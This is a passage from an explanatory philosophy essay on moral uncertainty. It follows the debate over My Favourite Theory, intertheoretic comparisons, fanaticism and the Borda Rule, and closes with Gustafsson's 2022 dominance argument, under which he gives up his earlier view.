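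Susan's choice is one of the easy cases, since her theories differ only over whether a chimpanzee's welfare counts. It also depends much less on the exchange rate than the 51% case does. Let one unit on the theory that counts chimpanzees be worth $k$ units on the other. Splitting the drug is the best option for any $k$ between 1/48 and 24.5. Under Lockhart's rule, which equalises the stakes, splitting still scores 0.97 and each alternative scores 0.5. Splitting does well because it is nearly the best option on each theory, so another option would be better only at an extreme exchange rate. In the 51% case, Gustafsson's numbers favour A if a unit on T2 is worth less than about a third of a unit on T1.

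Unlike the version Gustafsson and Torpman defended, Tarsney's coarse-grained version of My Favourite Theory can accommodate Susan's case, because it groups comparable theories and weighs the stakes within each group.

### Amplified copies

MacAskill and colleagues propose a universal scale to explain what makes comparisons between theories true. They think of choiceworthiness as a quantity like mass. Each option has an absolute amount of it, and theories can disagree about the amount. Two theories could therefore rank all options and gambles identically even though everything matters more on one of them. That theory would be an amplified version of the other.

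They illustrate this with a person who first believes that her friends' and family's welfare matters more than strangers', then decides that everyone's matters equally. She might conclude that her friends matter only as much as she had thought strangers did, or that strangers matter as much as she had thought her friends did. Both views are forms of utilitarianism and always recommend the same acts, but the second is an amplified version of the first and would have more influence if she also gave some credence to a rival theory.

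In 2022, Gustafsson granted the universal scale for the sake of argument and raised a new objection. Arguments for utilitarianism, such as the economist John Harsanyi's theorem about combining individual preferences, don't favour one version over an amplified copy. People therefore have no reason to divide their credence between the two one way rather than another. Expected choiceworthiness depends on this division, so it is still arbitrary.

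MacAskill and colleagues give a partial answer in their book. They say that people should judge amplified versions of a theory as they judge other moral claims, by intuition and argument, and should change their existing beliefs as little as possible. A prioritarianism on which a year of healthy life matters a million times more than it does on utilitarianism seems absurd. And someone who was moved by the simplicity of treating everyone alike has reason to adopt the less amplified utilitarianism. This advice helps people whose new theory developed from an old one, because the old theory supplies a reference point. It gives less guidance to someone comparing utilitarianism with a rights-based theory that has little in common with it. Gustafsson's objection is therefore strongest for such comparisons, about which the critics were already least confident.

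The problem remains unsolved, though few who work on it think it hopeless. In *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, Jennifer Carr finds that every existing solution faces objections and none has become orthodox, but that "there is reason for optimism". Carr prefers to do without theories and have a person assign credences directly to the amounts of choiceworthiness an option might have, then take the average. This avoids converting one theory's units into another's, but a sceptic can ask how someone torn between two theories would arrive at those credences without a common scale.

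### An objection that needs no comparisons

In another of the book's cases, Julia is a judge who is very confident that the defendant, Smith, is innocent of murder. A crowd outside will riot and kill several people if she acquits him today. She can convict him (A), call for a retrial (B) or acquit him (C). After a retrial, Smith would go free at a later date, when a riot is much less likely. The three theories she takes seriously only rank the options and provide no magnitudes:

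| Theory | Credence | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| A form of utilitarianism | 35% | A, B, C |
| A form of common-sense morality | 34% | B, C, A |
| A deontological theory | 31% | C, B, A |

Under both My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option, Julia should convict an innocent man. Yet conviction is the worst option on theories that have 65% of her credence, while a retrial is at least second best on all three. The critics' Borda Rule takes these lower rankings into account. With three options, the best scores 2, the middle one 0 and the worst −2:

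- **A:** 0.35 × 2 − 0.34 × 2 − 0.31 × 2 = −0.60
- **B:** 0.35 × 0 + 0.34 × 2 + 0.31 × 0 = 0.68
- **C:** −0.35 × 2 + 0.34 × 0 + 0.31 × 2 = −0.08

Gustafsson and Torpman's doubts about exchange rates are no defence here, because the calculation uses only rankings and credences. A defender of My Favourite Theory could attack the Borda Rule, which has its own trouble with sequences of choices and also depends on how one counts options. In a case from the book, a manager choosing between three applicants has 30% credence in the ranking A, B, C, 30% in B, C, A and 40% in C, A, B. The Borda Rule favours C. But if he counts hiring B as two equally good options, such as making the offer by letter or by phone, A beats C by 0.4 to 0. The critics found a similar fault in My Favourite Theory, which depends on how one counts theories.

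Some rules other than the Borda Rule would also choose a retrial in Julia's case. A retrial is better than conviction according to theories with 65% of her credence, and better than acquittal according to theories with 69%, so any rule that selects the option that wins every head-to-head contest would choose it.

Carr instead questions whether anyone should take a merely ordinal theory seriously. Suppose the options are to give $5,000 to a malaria charity, to give $4,999, or to bomb a school. A theory that only ranks options can put them in this order, but it can't imply that the bombing is much worse than the smaller donation. Carr calls this absurd. If Carr is right, Julia's theories must include magnitudes that the table omits, and those could matter to her decision. But adding magnitudes wouldn't help My Favourite Theory, which would ignore them along with the lower rankings.

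### Fanaticism

A rule that is sensitive to stakes can be too sensitive. In an example from MacAskill and Ord, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He has 99% credence in utilitarianism, on which lying is better by 9.9 units. The other 1% is in an absolutist theory on which lying is never permissible, whatever the consequences. If the absolutist theory gives lying a value of minus infinity, then

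$$EC(\text{lie}) = 0.99 \times 9.9 + 0.01 \times (-\infty) = -\infty$$

Refraining from the lie has an expected choiceworthiness of 0, so if Doug maximises expected choiceworthiness, he should let ten people die because of a theory he is almost certain is false. Under My Favourite Theory, he should tell the lie.

MacAskill and Ord admit that the problem is even worse. Doug should also have a little credence in a theory on which letting the ten die is infinitely wrong. Both options then have an expected choiceworthiness of minus infinity, so Maximize Expected Choiceworthiness can't recommend either. The same would be true of every real decision.

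Their main reply is that factual uncertainty raises the same problem, since nobody should be completely certain that churchgoing doesn't lead to an infinitely good heaven. They know of no fully satisfactory solution, but they expect whatever works for factual uncertainty to work for moral uncertainty too. They also suggest two ways to soften the problem for moral theories. One is to treat absolutism as merely ranking options, in which case Doug should lie according to the Borda Rule. The other is to reconsider the exchange rate between the theories. The calculation above assumes that saving a life matters equally on both. If a lie is instead equally bad on both, saving lives has only infinitesimal value on absolutism, while on utilitarianism the good done by Doug's lie is 99 times as great as the badness of a lie. Doug should then lie as long as his credence in this version of utilitarianism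 is at least one ninety-ninth of his credence in absolutism.

The main reply depends on moral and factual uncertainty being alike in this respect, which amplified theories give a reason to doubt. People can usually dismiss a far-fetched factual claim about enormous stakes because the evidence is against it. But if Gustafsson is right, no evidence or argument counts against an amplified copy of a theory any more than against the original. If a person's credence halves each time the amplification increases tenfold, it might be 1/2 in the original, 1/4 in a version where everything matters ten times as much, 1/8 in one where it matters a hundred times as much, and so on. For an act worth one unit on the original, these theories then contribute 0.5, 2.5, 12.5 and so on to its expected value, growing without limit. To keep the total finite, credence would have to shrink by more than a factor of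 ten at each step. MacAskill and colleagues can say that wildly amplified theories are implausible, but they need a reason to think the implausibility increases that fast.

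## Does the view keep choices consistent when credences change?

Gustafsson and Torpman's main argument for My Favourite Theory was that its followers choose consistently over time without comparing theories. The argument covered only people whose credences stay fixed. In 2022, Gustafsson argued that followers who expect to learn something can choose inconsistently, and he gave up the view.

He starts from the single choice described earlier, between a "bold" option worth 5 on T1 and 1 on T2 and a "safe" option worth 4 on both. My Favourite Theory recommends the bold option to anyone with slightly more credence in T1 than in T2, and critics can call this reckless only by comparing the two theories' units. His new case uses the same numbers but doesn't require that comparison.

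### Waiting for an argument

Suppose you divide your credence evenly between T1 and T2. You know from reliable sources that a new paper contains a compelling argument for one of them, but not which, and you think each equally likely. Once you read it, your credence in the theory it supports will rise to 1/2 + *e*, where *e* is less than 1/4. You will then face one of two choices:

| What the paper supports | Option | Value on T1 | Value on T2 |
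|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Bold | 5 | 1 |
| T1 | Safe | 4 | 4 |
| T2 | Bold | 1 | 5 |
| T2 | Safe | 4 | 4 |

Under My Favourite Theory, you must take the bold option whichever theory the paper supports, because that theory will be your favourite and will value the option at 5 rather than 4.

Now consider this plan before the paper arrives, on the assumption that T1 is true. You think the paper has a 50% chance of supporting T1, but that isn't the chance you should use here. If the argument is going to raise your credence in T1, you must think such an argument more likely to turn up if T1 is true than if it is false. The definition of conditional probability gives the exact figure:

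$$P(\text{supports T1} \mid \text{T1}) = \frac{P(\text{T1} \mid \text{supports T1}) \times P(\text{supports T1})}{P(\text{T1})} = \frac{(1/2 + e) \times 1/2}{1/2} = 1/2 + e$$

On T1, the expected value of being bold whatever the paper supports is therefore

$$(1/2 + e) \times 5 + (1/2 - e) \times 1 = 3 + 4e$$

Choosing the safe option whatever it supports is worth 4. Since *e* is less than 1/4, the bold plan is worth less. The case is symmetrical, so the same holds on T2.

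Let *e* be 0.1. If T1 is true, the paper has a 60% chance of supporting it, in which case you get 5, and a 40% chance of supporting T2, in which case you get 1. That averages 3.4. There are four possible plans:

| Plan | Expected value on T1 | Expected value on T2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bold either way | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Bold only if the paper supports T1 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Bold only if the paper supports T2 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
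| Safe either way | 4 | 4 |

My Favourite Theory requires the first plan, although the last is better on both theories.

The case works because its second choice mirrors its first. In the single choice, the possible gain was in T1's units and the possible loss in T2's. Here, each theory has a possible gain of one unit after one piece of news and a possible loss of three after the other, so you can compare the gain and the loss on that theory's own scale. If you multiply all of T1's values by ten, the bold plan is still worse on T1, by 34 to 40.

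The failure occurs only if the news is fairly weak. If the paper would leave you more than 75% confident in the theory it supports, the bold plan would be better than the other plan according to both theories.

### The principle at stake

This plan violates what Gustafsson calls the Weak Principle of Theory-Conditional Plan Dominance. The principle forbids following a plan if another available plan has a greater expected value on every theory in which you have some credence. A plan is available if you could intentionally follow it.

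The principle is hard to reject. You don't know whether the T1 column or the T2 column is right, but "safe either way" is better than "bold either way" in both, so moral uncertainty gives you no reason to choose the worse plan.

Unlike Ursula, you aren't certain to lose, because being bold gets you 5 if T1 is true and the paper supports it. But the loss becomes certain if we add an offer. Suppose that, before the paper appears, someone offers to bind you to the safe option, which would then be worth 0.5 units less on each theory's scale. You foresee that, if you refuse, you will be bold whatever the paper supports. Refusing is then worth 3.4 on each theory and accepting 3.5, so both theories favour accepting. You end up with 3.5 for certain, when you could have refused the offer, chosen the safe option and had 4 for certain.

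### Possible escapes

One response is resolute choice: adopting a plan at the start and keeping to it even if it later stops looking best. Before the paper arrives, T1 and T2 each favour the plan of being bold only if the paper supports that theory. Neither permits the plan "bold either way", so a resolute follower of My Favourite Theory would avoid it.

Gustafsson objects that this person would be ignoring moral evidence, which doesn't seem conscientious, and that the starting point has no special authority over later choices. Resolute choice also gives up much of the original view, because someone who adopts T1's plan and then reads a good argument for T2 must keep following T1 even though it is no longer their favourite theory.

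It may also seem odd to assess plans at a point where you have nothing to choose. Gustafsson answers by adding an earlier choice between this problem and an exact copy of it. You then have a decision to make at the start, and the same plans are still worse.

A more technical objection is that the 60% figure above depends on conditionalizing on T1. One could instead use imaging, which transfers your credence in each possible world where T1 is false to the most similar world where T1 is true. Your credence about what the paper supports then stays at 50%.

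Imaging wouldn't rescue My Favourite Theory, because the bold plan would then be worth only 3 on each theory. Gustafsson rejects it because it would also condemn Maximize Expected Choiceworthiness in cases where theories do share a unit. Suppose they do, and the paper will raise your credence in the theory it supports to 75%. On that theory the bold option is worth 5 and the safe one 2, while on the other theory they are worth 1 and 6. The expected values after reading the paper are

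- **Bold:** 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 1 = 4
- **Safe:** 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 = 3

Maximize Expected Choiceworthiness therefore recommends being bold either way. When you assess the plans in advance, conditionalizing gives the same values on each theory, 4 for the bold plan and 3 for the safe one. Imaging reverses these values, so a dominance principle that used imaging would forbid a sensible plan.

The least realistic feature of the original case is that the paper's conclusion determines which options you face. Gustafsson removes this feature by letting a separate chance event, with even odds, decide which of two choices you face, so you might face either one whatever the paper concludes. In both choices, the safe option is worth 6 on each theory. The bold option is worth 7 on T1 and 1 on T2 in one choice, and 1 on T1 and 7 on T2 in the other.

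Under My Favourite Theory, you take the bold option whenever your new favourite values it at 7, and the safe option otherwise. On each theory, the expected value of this plan is

$$(1/2 + e) \times \frac{7 + 6}{2} + (1/2 - e) \times \frac{6 + 1}{2} = 5 + 3e$$

Always choosing the safe option is worth 6, which is more than the alternative whenever *e* is less than 1/3. When *e* is 0.1, for example, the alternative is worth 5.3. The problem therefore doesn't depend on any link between the moral evidence and the stakes.

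### The critics' methods fail too

The argument applies to far more than My Favourite Theory. Without intertheoretic comparisons, we can say only that two theories disagree about the single choice and that one is slightly more credible. A conscientious person seems to have no alternative but to follow the more credible one. Gustafsson adds Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that options you can no longer reach make no difference to what you should do now. Given this principle, a method that recommends the bold option in the single choice must recommend it whatever the paper supports.

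With *e* at 0.1, My Favourite Option favours the bold option because it is 60% likely to be right. The Borda Rule gives the bold option a score of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, against −0.2 for the safe option. Variance normalization rescales the theories so that the values each assigns to the options have the same variance, a measure of spread, and then maximizes expected value. With two options, this makes the difference between them equally large on both theories, so the rule chooses the option ranked higher by the more credible theory. Tarsney's coarse-grained version of My Favourite Theory also fails if the theories can't be compared.

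This is awkward for MacAskill and colleagues, who recommend variance normalization for theories that measure choiceworthiness in degrees but share no unit. It is less of a problem for their use of the Borda Rule, which they reserve for theories that only rank options. Gustafsson's cases assume theories that measure value in degrees. Theories that only rank options don't assign expected values to plans, so the dominance principle doesn't apply to them.

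Let one unit on T2 be worth *k* units on T1, and let *e* be 0.1 again. If the paper supports T1, the bold option maximizes expected value only when 0.6 is greater than 0.4 × 3*k*, so *k* must be below 1/2. If it supports T2, the bold option does so only when 0.6*k* is greater than 0.4 × 3, so *k* must be above 2. No single exchange rate makes the bold option best both times. Variance normalization goes wrong by setting *k* at 1/3 in one choice and at 3 in the other, which makes the bold option best in both.

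MacAskill and colleagues anticipate a complaint about shifting rates. They reply that their rules only offer a principled way to make decisions when theories can't be compared, and don't describe how the theories really compare. That reply doesn't answer Gustafsson's objection, which is about the plan a person ends up following, whatever the rates mean.

The critics could avoid the problem by normalizing over all conceivable options instead of the available ones, which would set the same exchange rate between theories for every choice. They tentatively reject this, partly because nobody could work out where an option stands among all conceivable ones. Gustafsson adds that on some theories, such as total utilitarianism, value has no upper limit, so the variance may be undefined. The critics can keep the variance finite by assigning weights to the possible options, but Gustafsson finds the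 proposed weights unmotivated. One proposal bases them on a person's fundamental prior credences, and he doubts that what you should do now depends on credences you had in the past.

### The dispute over value pumps

The critics have changed their approach to sequences of choices. In their article, MacAskill and Ord used Ursula's trades as their first objection to My Favourite Option. They also cited Rabinowicz's result that looking ahead doesn't always avoid the problem. The corresponding chapter of the book draws heavily on the article but omits Ursula. They object there that My Favourite Option ignores how much is at stake.

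The most likely explanation is that the book's own rules allow the same kind of cycle. In the earlier example of a manager choosing between three applicants, the Borda Rule favours C. If A withdraws, it favours B over C, by 60% to 40%. When the manager compares the applicants in pairs, C beats A, B beats C, and A beats B, so he could start with A and keep swapping until he has A again, or a slightly worse version of A.

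MacAskill and colleagues accept this, though they say one could reasonably find it a compelling objection. They rely on Ahmed's defence of cyclic preferences. Gustafsson replies that minimal backward reasoning defeats it, citing a 2020 paper he wrote with Rabinowicz. The book doesn't explain why Rabinowicz's earlier result, which the article had treated as decisive, no longer settles the matter.

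Doubts about value pumps don't weaken Gustafsson's 2022 argument. Ursula makes several choices, so it matters whether she can foresee the later ones and adjust. In Gustafsson's main case, you make only one choice, after reading the paper, so there are no later choices to foresee. The critics also say that whether to choose the best sequence of actions is a separate question from theirs. But if they answer it by telling people to keep to the best plan, they are recommending resolute choice and need to reply to Gustafsson's objections to it.

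### Where Gustafsson ends up

Maximize Expected Choiceworthiness satisfies both the dominance principle and Decision-Tree Separability as long as the exchange rates stay the same throughout. The rates needn't be correct, or even justified. In the main case with *e* at 0.1, any *k* between 1/2 and 2 leads to the safe option whichever of the two pieces of news arrives, while a lower or higher *k* leads to the bold option after only one of them. None of these plans is worse than another on both theories.

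Gustafsson still sees no way to choose the rates that isn't arbitrary. Besides the universal scale, he considers a proposal by the philosopher Stefan Riedener, based on Harsanyi's theorem. If your overall judgements about options under moral uncertainty satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory and a dominance condition, you can derive exchange rates from them. But many sets of judgements satisfy these conditions, and Gustafsson thinks the choice between them is arbitrary too.

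He concludes that the principle he and Torpman opposed in 2014 "might still be our best approach to moral uncertainty", even if its recommendations are partly arbitrary. This is a considerable concession, but it doesn't amount to agreement with MacAskill and Ord, who think at least some comparisons between theories are true.

The other possibility he leaves open is that rationality requires moral certainty, which would remove any need for exchange rates. He admits that this isn't much help to people who are uncertain, since it doesn't tell them which theory to be certain of. Such a requirement is also hard to reconcile with his case against resolute choice, which relied on the idea that a conscientious person responds to new moral evidence.

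### Who defends the view now?

The change of mind is Gustafsson's. Torpman's present view is unclear, since he isn't an author of the 2022 paper and doesn't appear to have published on My Favourite Theory since 2014.

There seems to be no published reply to the 2022 argument. The 2024 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry names only Gracely, Gustafsson and Torpman as defenders of My Favourite Theory and reports that Gustafsson "recants". It lists his argument as a third difficulty for the view, after its neglect of less credible theories and its dependence on how one counts them. MacAskill and Tarsney are two of the entry's three authors, so it isn't a neutral survey, but it suggests that the view now has little support.

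Other recent work focuses on the alternatives. Baker's *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (2024) examines whether Maximize Expected Choiceworthiness can avoid domination by improbable theories with enormous stakes. Patrick Kaczmarek, Harry Lloyd and Michael Plant consider bargaining in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (2025), and Lee Elkin considers voting theory in *Normative Uncertainty Meets Voting Theory* (2024).

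People who reject all comparisons between theories could instead join Weatherson and Harman in denying that moral uncertainty affects what one should do. But this has a similar problem when moral and factual beliefs are linked, as they are in Gustafsson's main case. According to the Stanford entry, Abelard Podgorski argued in 2020 that ignoring a person's moral beliefs in such cases can mean recommending an act that is certain to be morally worse than an available alternative.
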